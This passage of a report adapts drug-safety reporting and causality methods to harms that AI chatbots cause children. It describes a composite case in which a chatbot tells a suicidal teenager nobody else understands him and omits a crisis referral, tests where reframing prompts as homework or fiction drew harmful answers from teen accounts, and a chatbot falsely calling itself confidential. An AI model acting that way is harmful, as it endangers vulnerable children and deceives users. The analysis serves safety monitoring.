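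In the Levothyrox case, symptoms most often started in June and July 2017, before the mass reporting began in August. Rivière (2018), writing for the French drug reference site VIDAL, argued that this weakened the media explanation. That argument depends on the dates being right, and most patients gave them after the controversy had begun. Someone who blames a new tablet may remember the symptoms as starting soon after the switch. With chatbots, timestamped transcripts can establish when a conversation took place. Analysts also need to allow for reporting delay, which averaged 170 days in the self-driving data, because the latest events will look rare until their reports arrive.

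A second test is to ask what prompted the report. The form could list a few answers, such as a news story, a lawyer, a teacher, a button in the app or something the reporter noticed independently. It should include a note that the answer will not affect whether staff take the report seriously. Otherwise, people who saw a news story may hide it.

Analysts can also check reports about similar products that were not in the news. If reports rise for several companion apps after a story about one of them, parents have probably become more willing to report. A rise for the named app alone is harder to interpret, because either publicity or a real fault could cause it. In that case, analysts can compare reports from different places. About 30 countries used the new Eltroxin tablets, and none of those New Zealand consulted had seen a comparable rise in reports. If an operator releases the same chatbot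 update everywhere, a serious fault should also lead to reports in places where the story received little attention, provided that people there have a way to report it.

The last test is to look for details that were not in the coverage. If unconnected families submit transcripts containing the same unusual phrase and no article has quoted it, publicity cannot explain the match. Analysts should keep a dated record of the coverage so that they can check this later. They can also see whether reports of harms not mentioned in the news have increased, as Faasse and colleagues did with symptoms. A vague report may still be true, because a distressed child may remember very little of what the chatbot wrote.

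### Whether to discount a surge

The case for discounting a surge is that publicity brings in more reports whether or not harm has increased, and some of the new reporters will blame the product for unrelated problems. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (2018), Dew, Gardner and colleagues reply that most drug reactions go unreported, so publicity can bring out true cases that would otherwise be missed. They see the Eltroxin surge as an example of better safety monitoring. A related article from Victoria University of Wellington, *The problem with new drugs on the market* (2018), suggests that safety agencies should monitor regional newspapers for concerns about drugs.

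A surge in reports is poor evidence that a harm has become more common, but it may contain the first good descriptions of a harm that was there all along. Underreporting means there are true cases to find, but staff still have to examine the new reports to see whether they are true. They should keep every report and read the serious ones first. They should also mark the dates of the publicity in the data, because a surge can distort comparisons between products.

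Dismissing a surge in reports can leave regulators unprepared, as happened in Israel when the new Eltroxin tablets arrived in February 2011. According to Kahan and colleagues (2013), in *A Natural Experiment in Mass Media Modulated Pharmacokinetics*, the manufacturer had not told the health ministry about New Zealand's reports when it registered the product, because it considered them mainly a media effect. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* says that without this information, the ministry could not take precautions in advance. Many doctors did not know that the tablets had changed, so they did not link their patients' symptoms to the new tablets.

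But the publicity that followed also did harm. Kahan and colleagues tracked 1,140 patients whose thyroid levels had been stable. The share of test results in the target range fell from 84.8% when the new tablets arrived to 67.5% in December 2011, two months after media coverage peaked, then recovered in January. The worst results came mainly from patients who had stopped taking their medicine. The researchers found no sign that the new tablets were seriously inferior to the old ones.

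Alarming stories about chatbots could also lead parents to act hastily, for example by suddenly taking away an app that a distressed child relies on. A public warning should therefore tell parents how to talk to the child, where to get help, and how to save and report the conversation.

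## Checking a report and judging what caused the harm

Staff reviewing a report about a child and a chatbot need to find out whether the exchange happened as described, whether the child was harmed, and whether the exchange caused or contributed to that harm. An operator's log can confirm what the chatbot wrote, and a hospital record or a teacher can confirm what happened to the child, but neither establishes what caused the harm.

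Staff should record the three answers separately. A transcript can be genuine even if the child who read it was not harmed, and a girl who has stopped eating may send a screenshot that someone else altered. If the form has a single "verified" box, a confirmed transcript will make the causal claim look stronger than it is, and one doubtful screenshot could lead staff to dismiss a real injury.

### What a report needs to contain

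Drug regulators accept a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient without a name, because staff only need to know that a real person exists and to recognise the case if someone reports it again. A report such as "I've heard this drug is bad for children" is invalid because it has no identifiable patient.

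| Drug report | Report about an AI product |
|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | One particular child, described by age or age group |
| Identifiable reporter | Someone staff can reach again, if only through a private code |
| Suspected product | The app or toy, and whether the child used a personal, family or school account |
| Suspected reaction | What the product did and what anyone noticed in the child; for a hazard, the behaviour alone |

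A report about an AI product should also include the model version, the age of the account and the transcript. Account age matters because a product may treat new and old accounts differently. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. The testers found that parents received warnings only from older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. On new accounts, no warning reached the parent even when testers spent as long as an hour on topics such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

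Whether parents receive a warning may also depend on the country. In another test, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, found that parent accounts in the UK and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while those in the US and Canada received none.

A parent who has none of these extra details should still be able to file a valid report. The operator can supply the version and the account's age, and perhaps confirm the child's age group. Eichen and Leong explain that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age and pass apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. An operator could confirm the bracket without giving out a name or date of birth.

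### Scoring completeness

A valid report may still have too little information to assess. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages VigiBase for the World Health Organization, scores each drug report with a method called vigiGrade. A report starts at 1 and loses a set proportion of its remaining score for each missing item: 50% for the time between starting the drug and the reaction, 30% each for age, sex, outcome and reason for treatment, and 10% each for five lesser items, including the dose. A report with no onset time and no age therefore scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The centre treats reports that score above 0.8 as well documented.

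For a chatbot, a report should probably be penalized most for omitting the date the child began using the product or the date someone first noticed a change. Leaving out the child's condition before using it should also carry a heavy penalty. A missing model version can carry a lighter one, since the operator can add it later.

The score measures only how fully a report is documented. A false report can score high if every field is filled in, and a frightened ten-year-old reporting real harm may leave most fields blank. Staff should use low scores to decide whom to contact for more information, starting with the serious cases.

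### Finding duplicates

A child's mother, her school counsellor and the operator may each file a report about her. Software checks drug databases for such duplicates by comparing pairs of reports. It adds points for each matching detail, with more points for rare details, and subtracts points for conflicting ones.

Common details are surprisingly weak evidence. Suppose two unrelated reports have a 25% chance of giving the same age group, 10% of naming the same app, 12% of coming from the same state, and 1 in 365 of giving the same event date. If these details are independent, the chance that all four agree is

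0.25 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 1/365 ≈ 0.0000082

Even at that low probability, roughly 410 pairs of unrelated reports would agree on all four details in a system with 10,000 reports, because it contains about 50 million pairs. Merging them would remove hundreds of children from the count. The exact time of a conversation, or an unusual sentence the child typed, is much better evidence that two reports describe the same case. A sentence from the chatbot is less useful, because the same model may have sent it to many children.

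When staff find duplicate reports, they should link them and count one child, but keep both accounts, because what a school counsellor saw is separate evidence from what the child's mother saw at home.

### Forged transcripts and organised false reports

Anyone can fake a chatbot transcript in about a minute by editing the text of a web page in a browser and taking a screenshot. Open reporting systems have always been vulnerable to false reports. The anaesthetist James Laidler once reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff removed it only after they contacted him and he agreed.

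The simplest way to check a reported transcript is to ask the operator to compare it with its own log. Since the operator has an interest in finding that the two do not match, an outside body should be able to check a sample of the cases where it says they don't.

A digital signature would reduce the need to trust anyone. When a family exports a conversation, the operator's software would compute a code from the exact text and a secret key. Anyone could use a published key to confirm that the text came from the operator, and changing a single word would make the check fail. An operator that deletes conversations could instead keep a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text and some random data. Nobody could recover the conversation from the hash, but an investigator could use it to confirm that a copy saved by the family was exact.

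Neither technique shows who was typing, or why the chatbot replied as it did. A teenager might, for example, have told it an hour earlier to play a cruel character. The export should therefore include the whole conversation and any custom instructions, not only the page that upset the parent.

Organised false reporting is harder to detect when staff read reports one at a time. Users angry about a new age limit might submit many false reports, or members of a forum might do it as a joke. Warning signs include dozens of reports with the same wording and reports of conversations that the operator cannot find. But parents in a support group may also copy a template, so staff should not delete similar reports automatically. They can leave these reports out of the published count and check a sample against the logs. Requiring proof of identity would stop more false reports, but it would also lose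 reports from teenagers who are too ashamed to give their names.

### Two scales for judging cause

Causality assessment is a structured judgment of how likely the product is to have caused the harm in one case. Drug assessors commonly use one of two methods. The first, from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), has six categories.

| WHO-UMC category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
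| Certain | The timing fits, illness or other drugs cannot explain the event, it eased on stopping and, if necessary, returned on restarting |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eased on stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
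| Conditional | More information is needed and may arrive |
| Unassessable | The information is inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The Naranjo scale, which a team in Toronto published in 1981, replaces that overall judgment with ten questions. Answers can add or subtract points, and the total runs from −4 to 13. The drug is classed as a definite cause of the reaction at 9 or more points, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. A second assessor can see exactly which answers they disagree with, but the answers are no more reliable than the evidence behind them.

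### A depressed teenager who confided in a chatbot

Leo is a composite, not a real boy. He is 15, and a doctor diagnosed him with depression in January. He started using a companion app in March, and his closest friendship ended in April. On 2 May the operator updated the model. Later that month Leo told the chatbot he wanted to die. It replied that nobody else understood him and gave no crisis referral. By then he was using it for three hours a day, up from half an hour in March. On 20 May he harmed himself and needed hospital care.

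His parents removed the app and he started therapy the same week. A month later he was much better. In August he reinstalled the app, and within days he was sleeping badly and avoiding his friends, though he did not harm himself. His parents removed it again.

The operator's log matches the family's screenshots, and the hospital confirms the injury. That answers the first two questions. On the third, an assessor using the Naranjo scale for the self-harm might score it like this:

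| Naranjo question, adapted | Yes | No | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after use began? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when use stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unclear) |
| Did it return when use resumed? | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not applicable) |
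| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Was it worse with more use, or milder with less? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did similar exposure cause a similar reaction before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The total is 2, so the app possibly caused the self-harm. The WHO-UMC method gives the same result, because depression and the lost friendship could also explain the self-harm. If the family had reported "depression" instead of "self-harm", the answer to the second question would change from +2 to −1, since the diagnosis came before the child started using the app. With the other answers unchanged, the total would be −1, or doubtful. Assessors should therefore define the harm precisely before scoring.

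Several of these points are weaker evidence than they seem. Leo improved after stopping, but therapy may be the reason, and people often report a problem at its worst and then improve anyway. A child may also become more upset after losing a companion app, much as some patients have withdrawal symptoms after stopping a drug, so getting worse after stopping would not rule out the product as the cause. The point for heavier use could have cause and effect reversed, because Leo may have talked to the chatbot more as he felt worse.

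The question about resuming use fits even less well. Leo lost a point because he did not harm himself when he resumed use in August, but he was in treatment by then and his parents acted within days. His lost sleep and withdrawal did return, and an assessor should score those as separate harms. No one should give a product back to a child to see whether self-harm recurs, so this evidence will only come from accidental returns to use like Leo's.

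The placebo and blood-test questions have no direct counterpart for AI harms, although a transcript partly substitutes for a blood test by showing what the child was exposed to. Until someone has tested whether independent assessors reach the same scores on a new set of questions, the WHO-UMC's verbal categories would be better than a numerical score, which would imply untested precision.

### Replaying the conversation

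Investigators can usually test an AI system more directly than a drug. They can restore the model version that Leo used, with the same system instructions, safety settings and saved memory, and give it the conversation up to his last message before the harmful reply. The closest equivalent for a medicine is analysing a tablet that the manufacturer kept from the same batch.

Replaying the conversation once provides little evidence, because the reply varies. Suppose the operator replays it 200 times on the May version and 14 replies, or 7%, discourage Leo from seeking help (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 11%). If only one of 200 replies from the April version does so, the update probably made this behaviour more common. That finding is worth acting on whatever caused Leo's injury, because other children are using the same version.

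If none of the 200 replies is harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies at 1.5%. The original reply could still be genuine and rare, or the investigators may have missed a setting.

A replay of the conversation can also miss harmful answers if it stops too early. The Center for Countering Digital Harm put 30 questions to each of four ChatGPT teen accounts, starting a new conversation for each question. According to Brinsa, the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 conversations, often describing the question as homework or fiction, and 49 of those produced a harmful answer. Stopping after the first answer would have missed half of the 98 harmful conversations.

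Investigators can avoid this by supplying the full history, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. But they first need to authenticate the transcript, because language models tend to continue in the style of what came before. A forged history full of cruel replies might well lead the real model to produce another one, and the replay would then seem to confirm a conversation that never took place.

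Even a perfect replay shows only how the product behaves, not whether Leo believed the reply or would have been safe without it.

### When the distress came first

Distressed people seem to seek out chatbots. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 49% of people with self-reported mental health issues had used chatbots for support. In a separate representative sample of 2,000 US adults, 24% had used a language model for mental health purposes. The samples differ and neither figure is about children, but the higher rate among people with mental health issues is consistent with confounding by indication.

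The order of events can also mislead assessors. A child may turn to a chatbot in the early weeks of a depression that nobody has noticed. When the parents do notice, the depression appears to have started after the child began using the chatbot. Drug researchers call this protopathic bias. It occurs when someone takes a medicine for early symptoms of an undiagnosed illness, and the medicine is later blamed for the illness. Assessors should read the child's first conversations as well as the last. If Leo was already describing hopelessness on his first evening with the app, the app did not start his hopelessness.

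Some cases will be coincidental. The Stanford document also cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users show suicidal intent in conversations with its chatbots each week. With that many people at risk, some would harm themselves after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect.

None of this rules out the product as a cause, because a chatbot can make an existing illness worse. Suppose 1,000 depressed teenagers use a chatbot, and ten of them would harm themselves in a given month without it. If the chatbot raises the risk by half, 15 will do so, but an assessor cannot tell from the 15 files which five injuries it caused. The assessor would rate each case "possible", and the operator could truthfully reply that each child was already depressed.

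The Naranjo scale gives especially low scores to such cases. If a depressed child never goes back to the app, has had no similar reaction before, and suffers a harm that nobody has yet documented, the case can score at most 4 after the deduction for other possible causes. That rates only as "possible". Regulators do not excuse a medicine because the patient was already ill, since most people who take medicines are. Likewise, an operator that knows unhappy children confide in its chatbot has to design for them.

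In a case like Leo's, assessors should therefore ask what started the distress and whether the chatbot's behaviour made it worse or kept the child from getting help. The missing crisis referral is relevant to the second question even if a lost friendship started the distress. Estimating how many more injuries occur than would without the product requires population studies that compare users with similar children who do not use it.

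### MARCA and automated assessment

FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, and assessing each one by hand is slow. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) tested whether language models could help. MARCA divides the job among four AI agents. One summarises up to three research articles, another checks whether the drug's label lists the reaction, and a third decides whether a clinician can observe the reaction or only the patient can feel it. The fourth weighs the timing, other possible causes and the rest of the evidence.

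The researchers compared MARCA-assisted Naranjo scores with expert scores for 1,562 drug-reaction pairs from 215 FAERS reports. The final categories agreed for 79.4% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.587.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts rated 867 of the pairs doubtful. A program that always answered "doubtful" would have agreed with them 55.5% of the time. A single report also supplied 371 of the pairs. A junior assessor had to turn MARCA's reasoning into scores, and apparently the same assessor had drafted the expert scores, which a senior colleague then reviewed. This could have made the two sets of scores more similar.

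Agreement was weakest on alternative causes (kappa 0.269), the question that matters most for a child like Leo. MARCA-assisted scores were lower than the experts' in 205 pairs and higher in 23. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the system should support expert judgment and not replace it.

Many of the other answers matched only because drug reports rarely contain the details needed to judge. On five of the ten questions, including whether the reaction returned when the patient restarted the drug, every pair scored zero in both assessments. Chatbot logs could supply some of the missing details, such as exact dates and hours of use, so automated assessment might eventually work better for AI products than for drugs.

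MARCA would need substantial changes first. It classes all psychiatric disorders as symptoms, so most harms from chatbots would not receive the point for objective evidence. It also cuts the case description to 1,400 characters, or about 250 words, while a teenager's conversations with a companion app can run to hundreds of pages. For now, a similar tool would be most useful for building a timeline and listing missing information. Operators should not rely on their own model to judge reports about that model.

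### Consent and children's data

Full transcripts can reveal patterns that a form would miss. The Stanford document describes an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of those who fell into delusional spirals had formed a strong bond with the chatbot and believed it was sentient. Everyone in the group had reported harm, so the logs cannot show how often similar conversations end well. Full transcripts also contain material that most people would not want a stranger to read.

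The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. Parents can ask a service to delete this information, and the service may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary. An angry parent might delete everything and only later decide to report a problem. Before carrying out a deletion request, the service should therefore ask whether the parent wants to save a signed copy or make a report.

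A parent's consent may be enough in law, but a 15-year-old also has an interest in who reads his messages. The form could ask him separately whether staff may use the coded facts, read the relevant conversation or share it with researchers. If he is in immediate danger, staff should act without waiting for an answer.

The explanation should come from a person or a written notice, not from the chatbot. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing about Character.AI. When users asked whether it would share their conversations, the chatbot replied, "Not without your explicit permission", and called itself a confidential space. According to the filing, the company's privacy policy is "ambiguous" and suggests that the company could sell at least some chats.

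### Deletion and memory under Adam's Law

An earlier version of SB 1119 would have destroyed much of the evidence that a reporting system needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text set children's chatbots by default to an "ephemeral mode", in which operators permanently deleted each conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent memory. Under this default, a parent who became worried about a conversation a week later could not have checked it.

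The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, drops that rule. Instead, "persistent conversational memory" is off by default, so the chatbot cannot use a child's earlier conversations in later ones. This default does not limit what the operator can store, so it protects children without destroying evidence. It also makes replay easier, because investigators do not have to reconstruct months of saved memories. For accounts with memory switched on, the operator would need to preserve the memory as well as the transcript.

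The law's three-year preservation rule covers only deaths, serious self-harm and imminent threats. If a mother reports that her son no longer sleeps, the operator may be free to delete the conversations the next day. Holding every reported conversation for perhaps 90 days would give staff time to decide whether they need it.

The law also bans operators from selling a child's personal information and limits the purposes for which they can share it. Legislators should make sure those purposes clearly include sending a transcript to an independent investigator. Parents still have the right to request their child's data under California privacy law, which gives them a way to get the transcript, along with everything else the child wrote.

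### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

An AI operator that fails may put its stored conversations up for sale. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including the chats from more than 21 million US accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The auction also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Those scores could be important evidence in an investigation because they may show what the company knew about a child in danger.

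The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million the day after it was formed. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would not have required the buyer to follow the existing privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and would have let the buyer resell the data. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale and advise the court on how it would affect users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

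Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that those users can keep using the service. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expects to complete it around 31 December, one day before Adam's Law takes effect, but the attorneys general argue that existing state law already forbids selling the data.

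Excluding the under-18 accounts will not protect every child. According to the states' court filing, the platform's age checks were inadequate between 2022 and 2025, and Brinsa infers that many children's chats are probably stored under accounts labelled adult.

The exclusion also raises a problem for investigators, because the company's announcement does not say who will hold the children's records after the sale, or for how long. If the company deletes them, families who have not yet reported a harm could lose their best evidence. The AI models are going to the buyer, so replaying an old conversation may depend on whether the buyer keeps the old versions. A court could deal with both problems by placing the children's records and the saved models with an independent custodian, who would release them only to the families or for an authorised investigation, and delete them after a fixed period.

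## Finding patterns by comparing reports across products

An assessor who reads one report about a depressed teenager can seldom rate the chatbot as more than a possible cause of the harm. Forty such reports about the same chatbot may still be informative if that type of harm makes up a larger share of its reports than of other products' reports. Disproportionality analysis tests for this difference. Such statistics are useful when reports arrive too fast for staff to read each one, according to the European Medicines Agency's drug-monitoring rules, the *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*.

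### From a table to a ratio

Suppose a reporting system holds 2,400 reports about children and AI products. Chatbot A, a companion app, accounts for 400 of them, and coders labeled 40 of those "encouraged self-harm". The other products together account for 2,000 reports, 60 of them with the same label.

| | Encouraged self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
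| All other products | c = 60 | d = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Total | 100 | 2,300 | 2,400 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of Chatbot A's reports by its share of the other products' reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40/400) / (60/2,000) = 0.10 / 0.03 = 3.33

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. Chatbot A has 40 reports with the code for every 360 without it, while the other products have 60 for every 1,940:

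ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (40 × 1,940) / (360 × 60) = 3.59

The PRR and ROR are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of the reports. Either could be high by chance, so analysts also calculate a confidence interval. For the ROR, the limits of the 95% interval come from

ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

which gives 2.37 to 5.44 here. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation for Chatbot A's larger share.

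### Expected counts and small numbers

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number analysts would expect if Chatbot A were typical. Of all 2,400 reports, 100 concern encouragement of self-harm. If the same proportion held for Chatbot A's 400 reports, the expected count would be

E = 400 × 100 / 2,400 = 16.7

The system has 40 such reports, or 2.4 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the expected count is based on the whole database, including Chatbot A's own reports. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 means the harm appears as often as expected and each additional point means a doubling. Analysts usually add 0.5 to both counts first, as in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of reports about a group of diabetes drugs:

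IC = log₂[(40 + 0.5) / (16.7 + 0.5)] = 1.24

The 0.5 makes little difference to Chatbot A, but it matters a lot when counts are small. Suppose another product, a talking toy, has only two reports, one of them about encouragement of self-harm. The expected count is 2 × 100 / 2,400 = 0.083, so the toy has 12 times as many of these reports as expected. That ratio is five times Chatbot A's, but it is based on a single report. Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts reduces the toy's ratio from 12 to 2.6, while Chatbot A's stays at 2.4. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls estimates based on little evidence towards 1, the ratio when there are as many reports as expected.

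The diabetes study also gives an approximate formula for the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, known as IC025. With O for the observed number of reports, it is

IC025 = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

This is 0.71 for Chatbot A, which is above 0. It is −2.4 for the toy, so the toy's single report is no evidence of an unusual pattern. Staff should still read the report, since it may describe a child in danger.

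Adding 0.5 applies the same fixed adjustment to every database. Empirical Bayes methods instead use the database itself to decide how strongly to shrink. Analysts first compare observed and expected counts for every combination of product and harm, which shows how widely the ratios usually vary. They then combine that general pattern with the reports on one product. In its simplest form, the adjusted ratio is

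(O + α) / (E + β)

where α and β come from the whole database. If most products had ratios near 1, the analysis might give α = β = 2. Chatbot A's ratio would then be 42 / 18.7 = 2.25, and the toy's would be 3 / 2.08 = 1.44. The version common in drug safety, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, uses a more flexible formula. Its score is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), and EB05 is the lower end of that score's 90% interval.

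### When a ratio deserves attention

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for the four measures. The chi-square statistic in the table is larger when the reports differ more from what chance alone would produce.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot A |
|---|---|---|
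| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.33, chi-square 39: passes |
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | Lower end 2.37: passes |
| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | Lower end 0.71: passes |
| Empirical Bayes | Lower end of 90% interval at least 2 | Lower end about 1.7 with α = β = 2: fails |

Chatbot A fails the empirical Bayes test mainly because the test's threshold is higher. It requires good evidence that the ratio is at least 2, while the ROR and IC tests require good evidence only that the harm is reported more than expected. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a European research project called PROTECT similarly found that analysts of drug data can choose a statistic mostly for convenience. They should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number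 of results staff can investigate.

For AI harms to children, a low threshold makes sense for deaths and encouragement of self-harm, where missing a pattern could have very serious consequences. The threshold could be higher for milder harms. A result above the threshold is only a flag for staff to examine, and Cutroneo and colleagues stress that someone must read the reports behind it before treating it as a signal. For example, if 25 of Chatbot A's 40 reports turned out to be duplicates, the app would have 15 reports out of 375 and a PRR of only 1.33.

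### How a news story inflates the ratio

Suppose a news story about Chatbot A prompts 200 more reports of encouragement of self-harm, all describing conversations that took place before the story. Chatbot A now has 240 such reports out of 600, and the other products' reports are unchanged:

PRR = (240/600) / (60/2,000) = 0.40 / 0.03 = 13.3

The PRR has quadrupled without any change in the product. Its 95% interval is now 10.2 to 17.4, so even the lower end is far above the original estimate. The interval accounts only for chance, and extra reports narrow it relative to the estimate even when publicity produced them. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because the count is no longer small.

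Lawsuits have had an even larger effect on drug reports. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million FAERS reports for drugs associated with osteonecrosis, the death of bone from loss of blood supply. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of a mass lawsuit over bone and kidney injuries, had an ROR of 157.9, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. The ROR was 6.33 among reports from health professionals alone, 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's. The lawsuits had greatly exaggerated the association, but a weaker one remained, perhaps because of HIV itself or patients' other medicines.

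A reporting system for AI products should likewise recalculate each ratio after excluding reports from lawyers and reports prompted by news stories. Restricting the analysis to reports from health professionals would be harder, since many children harmed by a chatbot never see one. Cutroneo and colleagues also suggest tracking the ratio over time and comparing it before and after the publicity. If Chatbot A's PRR was already 3.33 the month before the story, there was reason to investigate regardless of how the ratio changed afterwards.

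### How other products' reports can hide a signal

Publicity about another product can have the opposite effect. Suppose the news story is about Chatbot B, a new companion app with no earlier reports, and prompts 600 reports that it encouraged self-harm. Chatbot A still has 40 such reports out of 400, but the other products now have 660 out of 2,600:

PRR = (40/400) / (660/2,600) = 0.10 / 0.254 = 0.39

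Chatbot A's share has gone from more than three times the comparison share to less than half of it, and its IC has fallen from 1.24 to −1.21, although nothing about the app or its reports has changed. Drug safety specialists call this effect masking. Analysts can check for it by recalculating without the product that dominates the reports of a particular harm. Without Chatbot B, Chatbot A's PRR returns to 3.33.

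A surge in reports of one harm can also mask a signal for another harm in the same product. Suppose 40 of Chatbot A's 400 reports concern sexual content, compared with 5% of the other products' reports. The PRR is 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.8. If a news story then prompts 200 self-harm reports about Chatbot A, the share concerning sexual content falls to 40 out of 600. The PRR drops to 1.33, and its interval now includes 1. Analysts watching only the self-harm ratio could miss that the sexual-content signal has disappeared, so they should recalculate the ratios for the product's other harms without the reports that the story prompted.

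Qi and colleagues found clear evidence of masking in their osteonecrosis data. They checked 34 drugs with no plausible link to the disease, including antihistamines and blood pressure medicines, and expected RORs near 1. All 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. A few other drugs had attracted so many osteonecrosis reports that everything else looked unusually safe, even antihistamines, which do not protect bones. Removing reports about those few drugs raised other estimates about 2.35-fold.

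Severe masking seems to be rare in large drug databases. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) covered almost 50,000 combinations of drug and reaction. In EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, about 60% showed at least slight masking, but only 0.003% showed important masking. Removing the product with the strongest masking effect for each reaction still revealed 974 more flags, some of them for real reactions. Even slight masking can evidently hide a flag when a ratio is already near the threshold.

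A database of children's AI products would probably be more vulnerable than EudraVigilance because it would cover far fewer products, and one or two popular chatbots could easily supply most of the reports about a given harm. Analysts should therefore run the check routinely for serious harms, not only after a news story.

Masking also affects children's drug reports, many of which concern vaccines. Dodd, Păcurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, recalculated RORs for children in EudraVigilance after removing all the vaccine reports. The ROR rose for known drug reactions that people also commonly report after vaccination. It fell for reactions rarely associated with vaccines, because the vaccine reports had been adding to the total without adding cases of those reactions. Dodd and colleagues recommend removing vaccine reports only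 when the reaction is common in them. Reports about homework chatbots could distort an AI database in the same way, hiding a companion app's link to harms that both products cause and exaggerating its link to harms that homework chatbots rarely cause.

### Choosing what to compare

Chatbot A's ratio also depends on which products the analyst puts in the second row of the table. Suppose 1,000 of the other 2,000 reports concern homework helpers and 1,000 concern other companion apps. Suppose also that encouragement of self-harm appears in five of the homework reports and 55 of the companion reports.

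| Comparison group | Share of its reports | PRR for Chatbot A |
|---|---|---|
| All other products | 3% | 3.33 |
| Homework helpers | 0.5% | 20 |
| Other companion apps | 5.5% | 1.82 |

The comparison with homework helpers is the least fair. Children probably talk about loneliness and despair far more often with companion apps than with homework helpers, so companion apps have more opportunities to respond badly. This is confounding by indication again, and comparing Chatbot A with other companion apps reduces it. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* similarly compares each of eight ADHD drugs with the other seven, within the same age group.

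However, a narrow comparison can hide a fault that all the products share. If every companion app encouraged self-harm equally often, each would have a PRR near 1 against the others, and none would be flagged. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. One that damages the heart may stand out against all other medicines but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* notes that earlier analyses, mostly of vaccines, missed more real problems when they restricted the comparison group.

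Cutroneo and colleagues advise comparing a product with the full database first, then checking the result against narrower groups chosen in advance. For Chatbot A, this would show an excess over all products and a smaller excess over other companions. Analysts could also compare companion apps as a group with everything else. In the example, companions have 95 self-harm reports out of 1,400, against five out of 1,000 for homework helpers, a PRR of 13.6. A ratio that large would justify investigating the whole category, even though it partly reflects what children use companions for.

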